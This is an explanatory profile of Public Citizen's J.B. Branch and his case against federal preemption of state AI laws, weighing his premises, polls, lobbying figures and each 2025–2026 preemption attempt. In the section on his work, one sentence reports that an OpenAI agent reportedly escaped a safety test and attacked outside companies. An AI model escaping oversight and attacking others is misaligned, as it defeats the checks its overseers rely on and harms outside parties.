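# J.B. Branch of Public Citizen on State AI Laws and Federal Preemption

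## J.B. Branch, Public Citizen and the question of who may regulate AI

J.B. Branch directs federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) at Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group. He is best known for arguing that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI while it has no protections of its own to replace theirs. Since May 2025, he has argued against every major federal proposal to stop them. He does not object to national rules as such. In a syndicated column in April 2026, Branch (2026) expected Congress to set federal standards "one day", but he thinks state law is the only meaningful protection until then.

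### Career

Branch worked as a teacher before law school. He concentrated on juvenile justice at Georgetown University Law Center, according to *J.B. Branch*, a Tech Policy Press contributor biography from his time at Harvard Kennedy School. He went to Harvard after Georgetown for a master's in public administration, studied AI governance and technology policy, and held a Harvard/MIT AI safety fellowship.

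The Federation of American Scientists' *J.B. Branch* has the fullest list of his work before Public Citizen. He advised the US Department of Justice on the privacy problems of location-tracking devices and registries for people with autism. He held a legal fellowship at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, where he promoted AI policies consistent with democratic values. He also helped build the infrastructure for Louisiana's automated expungement system. Expungement takes certain criminal records out of public view, which can help people get a job, housing or a driver's license. In Public Citizen's *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026), a staff interview in the organization's newsletter, Branch said the project taught him that technology can work for ordinary people if those in power care enough to make it do so.

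Branch came to Public Citizen after hearing its co-president, Robert Weissman, speak at Harvard Law School about authoritarian governments. The group happened to be hiring for the kind of role he wanted.

His title at Public Citizen has changed twice. Public Citizen called him its Big Tech accountability advocate in a June 30, 2025 press statement, *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), and Branch (2025) still used that title when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee on December 10. By the March/April 2026 newsletter he had become AI governance and technology policy counsel, and he still held that title on June 4, 2026, when Public Citizen released his statement against a House draft bill on preemption. In July 2026 Public Citizen quoted him as director of federal AI governance. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society gives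 his full current title as Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy. Some other biographies, including the Federation of American Scientists' page, still list him as counsel.

### Public Citizen and its division of labor

Public Citizen was founded in 1971 and counts one million members and supporters. According to its *About Us* page, it takes no government or corporate money and, with rare exceptions, stays out of partisan politics. Its staff lobby, sue the government, petition agencies, publish research and organize campaigns. AI is one of many subjects it covers, and other teams work on drug safety, trade, energy, climate and money in politics. The group also works on preemption in other areas of law, and its *Experts* page lists two Litigation Group attorneys, Allison Zieve and Adina Rosenbaum, who specialize in it.

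Branch has worked in Congress Watch, the division that presses the organization's positions on Congress and the federal agencies. Its managing director, Susan Harley, coordinates advocacy campaigns on issues ranging from financial reform and taxes to open government. Branch handles federal AI policy, from bills and hearings to agency oversight and government purchasing. In the spring of 2026, he was urging Congress to end federal use of Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company. In July, after an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a safety test and attacked outside companies, he called on Congress to question OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in public.

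Ilana Beller runs Public Citizen's state campaigns as Director of State AI Governance and Technology, the counterpart to Branch's position. She works with legislators of both parties in dozens of states and has helped pass more than 45 state AI laws, according to her staff biography, Public Citizen's *Ilana Beller*. Public Citizen drafts a model bill and then looks for sponsors. Beller (2025) recounted in *Regulating AI in the States* that the effort began with deepfakes in election messages (AI-made or AI-altered media that show a real person doing or saying what they did not). By late 2025 it included five model bills, the newest of them on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support.

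Rick Claypool, a third colleague whose name appears often in the group's AI work, is a research director in the president's office, outside Congress Watch. He writes reports on corporate wrongdoing and how corporate power distorts democracy, using government records from the federal to the city level.

In practice these roles overlap. In 2025, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to drop a ban on state AI safeguards. It was Beller who responded for the organization, in Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. In July 2025, Beller, Branch, Claypool and others at Public Citizen set out the federal laws the organization wants, including product liability for AI systems and labels on AI-generated content. The two directors' jobs also depend on each other, because Congress could later override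 any state law that Beller helps pass, and much of Branch's work is trying to prevent that.

Some of Public Citizen's work on AI does not carry Branch's name. On November 12, 2026, the organization and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop the development of advanced systems that, in the words of the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". This demand is much more drastic than anything in Branch's case for state authority, and attributing it to him would require further evidence.

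### What preemption does to a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, under the constitutional rule that federal law prevails. Everyone in the AI debate accepts that Congress has this power over a great deal of commerce, but they disagree about whether to use it. The disagreement continued in December 2026, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate offered competing views at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Much depends on what kind of federal law Congress passes, and a single state rule can illustrate the differences.

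Health insurers often decide whether a patient needs a treatment before they pay for it, a step called prior authorization, and software now does part of that work. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an issue brief from the health policy research organization KFF, cites a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey of 93 insurers in 16 states. It found that 84% used AI or machine learning for a range of tasks, such as disease management and prior authorization. In response, some states require a human to make any refusal. Illinois, for example, allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Public Citizen's model bill for legislators similarly bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse it, after considering the patient's history and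 the recommendation of the provider who requested the treatment. Such bills often fail. By late October 2025, Public Citizen's *Tracker* listed more than fifty entries, of which five had become law, in Arizona, California, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas.

Suppose a patient in a state with such a law asks for back surgery, and the insurer's software recommends a refusal. The law requires a doctor to read the file and decide. If the insurer issues the refusal based only on the software's recommendation, it breaks state law, and the state can act against it. Now suppose Congress passes one of three statutes.

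**(a) A federal floor** is a national minimum of protection that states may exceed. If Congress required every insurer to tell patients when AI played a part in a refusal, and left states free to require more, this patient would keep the doctor's review and gain the notice. A patient in a state with no AI law would also gain the notice. The Affordable Care Act already set a floor of this kind for people who appeal an insurer's decision.

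**(b) A federal ceiling.** A ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. Congress could pass the same notice requirement and add a sentence forbidding states to require anything more of insurers that use AI. That sentence would override the state's requirement for a doctor's review. The insurer would have to disclose the software's role but could then let the software refuse the surgery. If the federal law also required a doctor's review, this patient would lose nothing, but the state could no longer add other requirements, such as the quarterly check of the software's performance that Public Citizen's model bill suggests.

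Many workers are already in a similar position. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, exempts employers' self-insured health plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects it would likely displace state AI rules on claims review too. Most people with employer coverage are in self-insured plans. They rely instead on ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair" review, but no federal guidance yet explains what that means when software does the reviewing.

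**(c) A moratorium with no federal rule.** A moratorium bars states from enforcing AI laws, and in some versions from passing them, for a fixed period. The state's requirement for a doctor's review stays on the books, but no state official can enforce it during the ban, and Congress requires nothing of the insurer in its place. If the ban also covers new laws, a neighboring state that was about to adopt the rule must wait. The version the House passed in 2025 would have barred only enforcement, for ten years. A revised Senate text cut the period to five years, and the attempt failed.

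Under the moratorium, or under a federal ceiling that required only notice, the patient would still have some recourse. All 50 states have laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a federal statute aimed only at AI-specific laws would leave those in place. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals based on clinical questions. But the pledge is voluntary, and a suit over unfair practices comes after the refusal, when the patient has already gone without the surgery or paid for it. The state rule requires a doctor's review before a refusal. Patients have brought class actions over algorithmic denials in the past few years, and these were still unresolved as of May 2026.

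A "national standard" can be a floor that states may build on or a ceiling they may not exceed, so two people who support one may want opposite things. In a June 2026 letter to Congress, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), more than 130 organizations accepted a national approach but opposed a ceiling: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." The letter is the coalition's, not Branch's, but his own position rests on the same distinction.

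There is a real case for a ceiling. Companies complain that they must follow a patchwork of differing state laws at the same time, and KFF acknowledges that a single standard could be simpler for the public to understand and easier to build consensus around. But it worries that a federal government bent on deregulation would oversee the technology laxly. It also points out that preemption does not always bring the clarity its supporters expect. Courts are still working out whether ERISA displaces state laws on pharmacy benefits, and meanwhile patients do not know which protections they have. The case for a single standard does little to justify a moratorium, which would give companies uniformity only by stopping every state from enforcing AI rules against them, and would leave patients with no standard.

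### Enforcement and the "AI race"

In the 2026 staff interview, Public Citizen asked Branch what one thing he would change about technology policy with a magic wand. He chose stronger enforcement rather than a new statute, and said he wanted officials in Washington and the states to pursue companies "doggedly" for harm to people or to democratic institutions. The answer fits his opposition to moratoriums fairly closely. In the surgery example, the state's law stays on the books, but the patient loses the enforcement Branch put first, because no official has the power to make the insurer obey the law.

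When asked what policymakers get wrong, Branch cited the belief that national security depends on "winning the AI race". He said that security restrictions keep defense-grade AI out of consumers' hands, and he thinks some lawmakers wrongly assume that the national economy is inseparable from AI development. He added that many economies have regulated AI and perform as well as the US economy or better, so the US need not choose between consumer protection and leadership in AI.

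The first reason works well for something like the insurance rule, since a doctor's review of surgery claims has no obvious bearing on military systems. It works less well for laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because there the worry is about what the model can do, whoever is using it. In his statement after the OpenAI incident in July 2026, Branch treated such systems as a possible national emergency and asked for federal powers to deal with one. So he accepts that advanced AI bears on security, but rejects the inference that security calls for fewer rules. In the economic comparison, he named no countries and no measure of performance in the interview, and a regulated economy could do well for reasons unrelated to its AI laws. The comparison is some evidence that regulation and growth can coexist, but a legislator could not use it to work out what a particular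 state law would cost.

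## Branch's argument for keeping state power over AI

Branch made his case in three main texts over eleven months. The earliest is a statement he signed for a House subcommittee hearing in May 2025, Public Citizen's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*. He widened the argument that December in his House testimony, *From Principles to Policy*. He then condensed it for newspapers in April 2026 in *AI needs rules -- and states cannot be forced to wait*, which ran beside an opposing column by Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia. Branch does not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

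1. AI is already harming people.
2. Congress has not acted against these harms, and the states have.
3. State rules have not slowed the AI industry.
4. Large companies can cope with differing state laws, because they build to the strictest state's standard and use it nationwide.
5. If Congress blocks state laws without passing its own, it leaves a vacuum, and the country has already seen with social media what follows when nobody regulates.

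He concludes that Congress should set a federal floor and let states exceed it.

### Premise 1: AI is already doing harm

In his 2025 statement, Branch listed harms from AI, including children who killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them, wrongful arrests that began with facial recognition, fake human avatars that defraud consumers, and autonomous vehicles that ran people over. In the op-ed, he added job applicants whom software rejects without explanation and thousands of workers who lose their jobs.

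His critics mostly accept that such things happen, but they doubt that new AI laws are the remedy. In *Congress must embrace sensible federal guidelines*, Steidler wrote that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, made the same point at more length in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*. He argued that a company that discriminates breaks the law whether it decides with AI, a spreadsheet or a dartboard. Castro would let states regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, much as states make cyclists wear helmets without regulating bicycle design.

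Branch's best reply comes from the part of his testimony about finance, where he argued that trading and lending software can shift risk or entrench discrimination long before anyone can prove fraud, and that by then the damage is done. This is a good argument for addressing harms that victims cannot easily see, and it supports rules that apply in advance, such as requiring a doctor to review insurance refusals. It is weaker for scams that are already crimes, where a separate AI statute may add little. None of the state laws he listed in 2025 would stop a layoff.

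### Premise 2: Congress has not acted, and states have

In May 2025 Branch counted bans on deepfake pornography in two-thirds of the states and laws against election deepfakes in half. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, according to a New York University count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a historical study for the Carnegie Endowment (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the 2025 total at more than 180.

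Branch's claim about Congress is slightly too strong. Castro points to the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes. In the op-ed, Branch wrote only that Congress had passed nothing "meaningful", which could be consistent with the existence of that law. His 2025 statement that Congress had failed to enact "even the most basic protections" is harder to reconcile with it.

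Castro also argues that advocacy groups have no reason to compromise in Congress while they can seek out the friendliest state legislature, and that preemption would get all sides to negotiate. His description is unfriendly but recognizable, since Public Citizen takes its model bills from state to state. But in the history that Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, the threat of state laws sent industries to Congress. Carmakers resisted California's emission limits in the early 1960s, then asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania considered limits of their own. Food manufacturers lobbied for a federal nutrition label after many states began considering labeling bills. Preemption might force advocates to bargain, as Castro says, but it would remove the industry's main reason to do so.

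Branch also denies that state legislators ambush Silicon Valley. He wrote in the op-ed that companies often help draft bills before anyone introduces them, and he cited OpenAI's push to steer a California bill on chatbots and teenagers. This answers the complaint about ambushes but somewhat weakens his own case, because if companies often help write state laws, those laws are a less independent safeguard than he suggests elsewhere in the column.

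### Premise 3: state rules have not slowed the industry

Branch relies mostly on company valuations to argue that state laws have not held back the AI industry. In the Public Citizen statement, he listed OpenAI at $300 billion, Palantir at $281 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, Scale AI at $25 billion and Perplexity at $14 billion, and argued that the industry would not be surging if state rules were unmanageable. In April 2026, he cited Nvidia's value of more than $4 trillion and the boom in data center construction, and said there was "no serious evidence" that state regulation hurts innovation.

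An industry can have high valuations and still be smaller, or grow more slowly, than it would have without the state laws. Branch offers no comparison that could settle whether the laws had this effect, such as one between similar companies working under different rules.

Most of the laws had also had little chance to slow anything. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the 2024 laws as mostly narrow. Twenty-two states barred AI-made child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, seventeen covered political advertising, and sixteen set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado passed a broad law with significant duties for developers. Branch cited it in May 2025 as an example of state leadership, but it was not yet in force. That summer, Colorado's legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, took effect on January 1, 2026, as OpenAI's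 Chris Lehane noted in *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026). When Branch first cited the valuations, the state laws most likely to burden a developer were therefore pending or not yet in force.

Investors look ahead, so a law can lower a company's value before it takes effect. Colorado's law does not seem to have worried many investors, which gives Branch's argument a little support, but they may have expected Congress to override it.

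Branch himself gives another reason to distrust the valuations. In December 2025 he warned Congress that the United States might be entering an AI investment bubble, with valuations far above what revenue could plausibly justify. He described circular financing, in which a large technology company invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the company's chips or cloud services, making the investment look like outside demand. He also pointed to heavy borrowing and weak evidence of productivity gains, and asked Congress to rule out a bailout. Four months later he again cited market values as evidence, without repeating the warning. He can hold both positions only if he limits his claim to state laws not having scared investors away. High valuations in a bubble could support that claim, but they could not show that the industry is healthy, and he had called it "thriving" in 2025.

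Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, drew on a longer record at a September 2025 hearing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). He argued that three decades of state laws on privacy, data security and data breaches made people willing to trust companies like Amazon with their card numbers, and that Silicon Valley flourished under those laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute credited the same growth to Congress, which preempted some state rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Neither man could say how the industry would have done under the other's policy, but Richards's version of the premise is better than Branch's because the laws he cited had at least been in force for years.

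The other common objection to state AI laws is competition with China. Branch called the arms race "manufactured" and said nobody had shown that consumer protection and competitiveness are incompatible. This does not fully answer Castro, who concedes that China regulates AI and objects only that it does so without conflicting sets of rules. The dispute is therefore about whether American state laws really conflict. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared chaos had not occurred, though they thought it still could.

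### Premise 4: large companies build to the strictest state's standard

Branch argued in the op-ed that technology companies do not need fifty separate systems. After California passed its Consumer Privacy Act, many firms designed their products to meet that law rather than make different versions for the other 49 states.

Building to the strictest state standard works when one rule is stricter than another. A company that lets every customer delete their data meets California's requirement and breaks no law in a state that requires less. But the approach fails if one state requires what another bans, which could happen if states dictated how chatbots discuss abortion or race, as Castro imagines.

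Steidler, Castro and *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, all concede that big companies can afford to comply with many state laws, but say that smaller ones cannot. The *Reason* article also hints that Anthropic may favor regulation because compliance costs keep out startups with little capital. Branch does not answer the objection about smaller companies in the op-ed. He wrote of Nvidia, Apple, Google and their peers, "These are not fragile startups", which is true but does not address whether startups can afford to comply.

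The critics give no measured cost, and Steidler's forecast that "billions" will go to bureaucrats and lawyers has no source. The burden also varies by law. The state bills on advanced models that Fu and Phillips-Robins examined in 2025 applied to major developers, while Colorado's law also covered businesses that use AI for decisions about jobs, housing or health care. A state legislature can exempt small firms without help from Congress.

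Critics argue that if companies everywhere build to California's standard, as Branch says, then California's legislature makes policy for Texans, who cannot vote it out. Adam Thierer wrote in his testimony for the hearing “AI at a Crossroads” that the idea of states as laboratories fails when one or two large states set the baseline for everyone.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law gave the House Judiciary Committee a more specific version of this argument. Farmers can build new pig pens to satisfy Californians, he said, but training a second frontier model for a single state is "a billion dollar undertaking", so a state rule on training binds the whole country. A 2026 opinion piece in Fortune dismisses the worry about a patchwork of state laws but also describes active states as "de-facto national standard-setters".

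Branch answers that building to the strictest standard is normal business practice. That explains what companies do, but not why voters in other states should accept it. A better answer is probably that Congress can override a single state's rule once it causes trouble. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in effect for less than a month when President Obama signed a weaker federal standard to replace it. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that overriding a state's rule makes sense when the rule stands alone, has real flaws and is likely to become the national standard. In their view, Colorado's law arguably met the first two conditions but not the last. Their reasoning supports overriding particular laws as they go wrong rather than barring every state in advance. But this approach requires Congress to be able to act quickly, and Branch's second premise is that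 it does not.

The premise is most convincing for consumer products and least convincing for training frontier models, where Fu and Phillips-Robins also think the case for federal rules is strongest.

### Premise 5: preemption without a federal law leaves a vacuum

Some members of Congress suggested in 2025 that they could block state laws first and write a federal one later. Branch called this "baffling", because they had no bill, no timeline and no plan. Past practice supports him, since Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

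Castro replies that companies would still answer to federal regulators and the courts under consumer protection, product liability and civil rights law. In the Public Citizen statement, however, Branch predicted that companies could avoid lawsuits and state attorneys general, and that victims of deepfake pornography would have no meaningful path to accountability. Who is right depends on the statute's wording. "Regulatory black hole" is an exaggeration if the statute preserves generally applicable laws such as negligence and fraud, but the danger is real if it does not. Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that the Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic* had read a federal law's reference to state "requirements" as including common-law duties, so a broad AI statute could block ordinary lawsuits unless Congress said otherwise.

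Branch told Congress in December 2025 that the leaders of the federal agencies had "eschewed oversight powers" and that mass layoffs had depleted the agencies' staff. A later administration could rebuild the agencies, but a ten-year moratorium like the one the House passed would outlast the administration he was criticizing.

His comparison with social media fits less well. He wrote that Congress deferred action for years while states were slow to respond, and that the public now lives with disinformation, privacy violations and a mental health crisis among teenagers. Castro rejects that history. But even in Branch's account, the states were slow rather than blocked, so the example shows the harm of inaction more than that of preemption. A closer parallel would be Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, including liability under state law.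 Branch mentions it in the testimony, but only as something technology companies called an absolute necessity.

### From the premises to a federal floor

Branch stated his conclusion in one of the six principles that close his testimony: "Federal law should establish a floor of protection, not a ceiling." In the 2025 statement, he had said the floor should include independent audits, protections against algorithmic discrimination and a ban on surveillance-based advertising.

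The five premises best support the narrower claim that Congress should not block state laws while it has nothing to put in their place. Once Congress passes a strong law, the complaints about a vacuum and about inaction no longer apply. To show that states should still be free to go further, Branch also needs the claim, made in his testimony, that AI changes faster than a "polarized and paralyzed" Congress can legislate. Castro thinks the danger is legislating too fast. He argues that legislatures pass bad laws when they panic, and cites the European Union's efforts to unwind parts of its AI law before it had fully taken effect.

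Steidler's position is closer to Branch's than the pairing of their columns suggests. He would leave states considerable room to regulate, for example on AI's effect on insurance rates, and he wants stronger whistleblower protections in federal law. He most wants to preempt state laws on model development, but Branch makes no exception for those laws in arguing for state power.

The nutrition label is an example of a compromise in which Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Branch's principle excludes this arrangement because it is a federal ceiling. But it would keep state officials enforcing the rules, which was his first choice when Public Citizen asked him for one change to technology policy.

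### What the polls show

Branch says the public supports his position. He told Congress that 97% of Americans agree AI safety and security should be subject to rules, citing a September 2025 Gallup poll, and offered the figure as evidence that the public "decisively" rejected the moratorium. He used the figure again in the op-ed. As he reports it, however, the result concerns whether AI should have rules, not whether Congress or the states should write them. Steidler, who wants federal guidelines, could agree with the 97% and still favor preemption.

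Two other poll figures in the testimony come from an August 2023 news article, published almost two years before the moratorium fight. In those polls, 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development, and 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Neither figure concerns state power, but Branch wrote that "consistent polling" shows public support for a floor over a ceiling.

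Branch wrote in the op-ed that more than 80% of Americans oppose the federal government overriding states' AI laws, "especially when children's privacy and safety are at stake". He named no pollster or date, so readers cannot check the question's wording, which his qualification suggests may have affected the answers.

### Money and lobbying

Branch blames industry money for Congress's repeated attempts to remove AI rules that he says the public wants. He testified that large technology companies spent over $764.5 million on politics in 2024 and 2025, that more than 75% of it went to Republican candidates, and that 46% came from Elon Musk.

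The total comes from *Robo-Trump*, by his colleague Claypool (2025), and Branch summarizes it loosely. Almost all the spending Claypool counted came from executives and investors rather than companies, and he included gifts that donors had only pledged for 2025. His 74% Republican share is the share from donors he classed as Republican-leaning, not the share given to Republican candidates. Without Musk's $351 million, it falls to about 52%. The donors also had many interests besides AI, and nothing in the figures links the money to preemption.

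Branch is more careful with the lobbying numbers in the op-ed, though he does not mention that his own organization produced them. In Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) used House disclosures to find that 3,570 of 13,699 federal lobbyists, or 26%, had worked on AI issues at least once in 2025. They counted autonomous vehicles and data centers as AI issues, but 90% of these lobbyists had mentioned AI itself. Many also lobby on other subjects. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the lobbyist-client pairs, and unions, universities and advocacy groups were the clients in the rest. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* separately reports that lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025.

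All this shows that the industry has access to Congress, but doesn't show what it asked for. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) is better evidence on preemption. The November news report described technology lobbyists and the Trump administration "aggressively pushing" lawmakers to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill. So there was an influence campaign, but it failed that year, as had the moratorium, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

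Branch returned to the theme in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Public Citizen replied with a statement in Branch's name, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, and in the headline accused the signatories of fighting to weaken or block safeguards. The charge is fair against a company that warns about dangerous models while lobbying against rules for them, but it fits others less well. The letter was about cyberdefense, not state law, and *Reason* had criticized Anthropic, one of the signatories, for actively calling for regulation.

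## His objections to each federal attempt to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Some of the federal proposals Branch has opposed would have blocked state laws without replacing them, but the most recent included a detailed federal safety regime. He has described all the proposals in much the same terms, so his objections fit some better than others.

### The House moratorium of May 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. With some exceptions, the ban covered state limits on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025). Branch first responded in Public Citizen's *GOP Plan to Prevent AI Regulation Is Unhinged, Dangerous*, where he called the ban "a gift-wrapped favor to Big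 Tech" that arrived just as states were starting to hold companies accountable.

The original text covered even criminal laws, but lawmakers exempted them after a backlash over deepfake pornography. In *Stop AI Preemption*, a fact sheet for advocates, Branch dismissed the exemption as no real win because "civil law is the main way people hold companies accountable."

The text supports the objection. The exemption would still let a prosecutor charge someone who broke a state criminal law by making a sexual deepfake of a classmate. But states mostly regulate companies through fines, licensing and lawsuits. One of Branch's examples was a North Dakota law that requires a doctor, rather than AI, to make prior authorization decisions. If an insurer there let software deny a surgery, the exemption would help the patient only if the law made that a crime.

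Branch also named a Utah law on mental health chatbots, Tennessee's ELVIS Act against voice cloning, and a Kentucky law that requires human oversight of state benefit systems. The Kentucky law is probably the weakest example, since a state can require its own employees to check benefit decisions even if it can't enforce AI laws against anyone else.

Other claims in the fact sheet are overstated. Branch wrote that no state could "pass or enforce" AI protections, although the House version barred only enforcement. He also wrote that states could not set up appeals for people whom AI wrongly denied food aid, but federal law already gives those applicants a right to a hearing.

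### Senator Cruz's broadband condition

In June, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a Senate version that kept the ten-year term but tied it to federal funding. States that kept their AI laws would risk their share of about $42.5 billion from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet service in underserved areas. Public Citizen warned that the Commerce Department could withhold the money or take it back. Cruz also left out the exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

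Branch's *Stop AI Preemption Fact Sheet* first says the Senate text would "block all state and local governments" from enforcing AI laws, and later says that states wanting to enforce them must forfeit broadband funding. The later description is accurate. The text set a funding condition, which is legally different from a ban, so North Dakota could have kept its rule on doctors by giving up the money. For a rural state counting on that money, though, the practical effect might have been much the same.

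In its *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium*, Public Citizen said the proposal would void the laws listed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also opposed the moratorium, was more careful. It rated more than a dozen state laws as likely, possible or unlikely to be blocked, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State AI Laws Likeliest to Be Blocked by a Moratorium*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) also concluded that the House and Senate texts could reach state laws on social media algorithms and data privacy, which supports Branch's complaint that the texts were too broad.

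### The "Trojan horse" of June 30

At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a revision that shortened the moratorium to five years and added carve-outs, including ones for laws that protect children and artists. In a Public Citizen statement on June 30, Branch called the new text "a clever Trojan horse". He objected to a catch-all clause against any state law that placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems, which he said made the carve-outs meaningless.

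For example, suppose a state requires every companion chatbot to check its users' ages and forbids sexual conversations with minors. The law protects children, so it seems to qualify for the carve-out. But a chatbot company could argue under the burden clause that the age checks apply only to chatbots, that it may have to retrain its model to comply, and that a website publishing stories by human authors has no such duty. If a court agreed that this burden was disproportionate, the state could not enforce the law for five years. The carve-out would still cover a general ban on soliciting children, which applies to people and software alike, but such a law was already the least likely to be blocked.

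A court might well have disagreed. Judges try not to read one clause in a way that makes another pointless, and "disproportionate" could mean out of proportion to the harm prevented. But the state could not have known in advance how a court would rule. The White House later used "undue burden" in its own proposal, and Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* pointed out that the phrase has no established meaning in preemption law. It comes from constitutional cases on interstate commerce, in which courts weigh the burden against the state's interests, and without that weighing only the burden would count.

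Branch had therefore found a real defect. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) criticized the same wording that day. But Branch overstated the effect when he said the clause would undermine "every consumer protection law passed at the state level". That claim assumes courts would choose the worst reading every time.

Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Branch told Congress in December that the vote was a "bipartisan rebuke" that should have ended the debate. The vote was less decisive than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. By September he was saying that the moratorium idea was "not at all dead".

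### The defense bill and the executive order

Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried to add similar language to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported that President Trump publicly backed a single federal standard. Opponents kept the language out of the bill in early December.

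Branch objected mainly to the procedure here. He testified that supporters were using national defense as political cover, in an unrelated bill, to override state laws "without public debate, hearings, or meaningful scrutiny". His criticism of the choice of bill is fair, but preemption itself had received some scrutiny at the September House Judiciary hearing.

He gave this testimony on December 10, 2025, at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on AI in finance. A draft executive order against state AI laws had already leaked, and Branch warned that it would use federal lawsuits to achieve the "nationwide invalidation of state AI protections". Trump signed the order the next day. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, found the signed order virtually identical in substance to the draft in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive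 Order* (2025).

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It cannot repeal a state law or forbid a state to enforce one. Federal law displaces state law only if it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. Each part of Executive Order 14365 therefore depends on something outside the order:

- It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can sue a state, but a judge has to decide whether the state's law stands.
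- It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the BEAD money, the part not used to build networks. The president can attach that condition only if the statute behind the program allows it.
- The leaked draft gave roles to the Federal Communications Commission, which was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was to explain how its statute overrides some state laws on deception. Neither agency can preempt more than existing statutes permit.

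Branch's own organization described the order more accurately than he did. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order*, which he cited in his testimony, concluded that the draft "does not directly preempt or invalidate any state AI law". The order also did not stop states from legislating. In the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) found that six months after the signing, states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower bills.

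Events in Colorado give Branch's warning some support. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, months before the order.

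In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a statute preempting state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI, which the order could not do. Its four-page framework would have kept generally applicable laws but barred states from regulating AI development at all. As Just Security noted, the only duties it proposed for developers concerned child safety. Branch's complaint about a vacuum applies to this framework about as well as it does to the 2025 moratorium.

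### The sandbox bills

Branch also attacked two bills on regulatory sandboxes at the December hearing. Sandboxes let a firm test a product under supervision while some rules are waived. The bills were Cruz's SANDBOX Act and the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act from French Hill, chairman of the committee holding the hearing.

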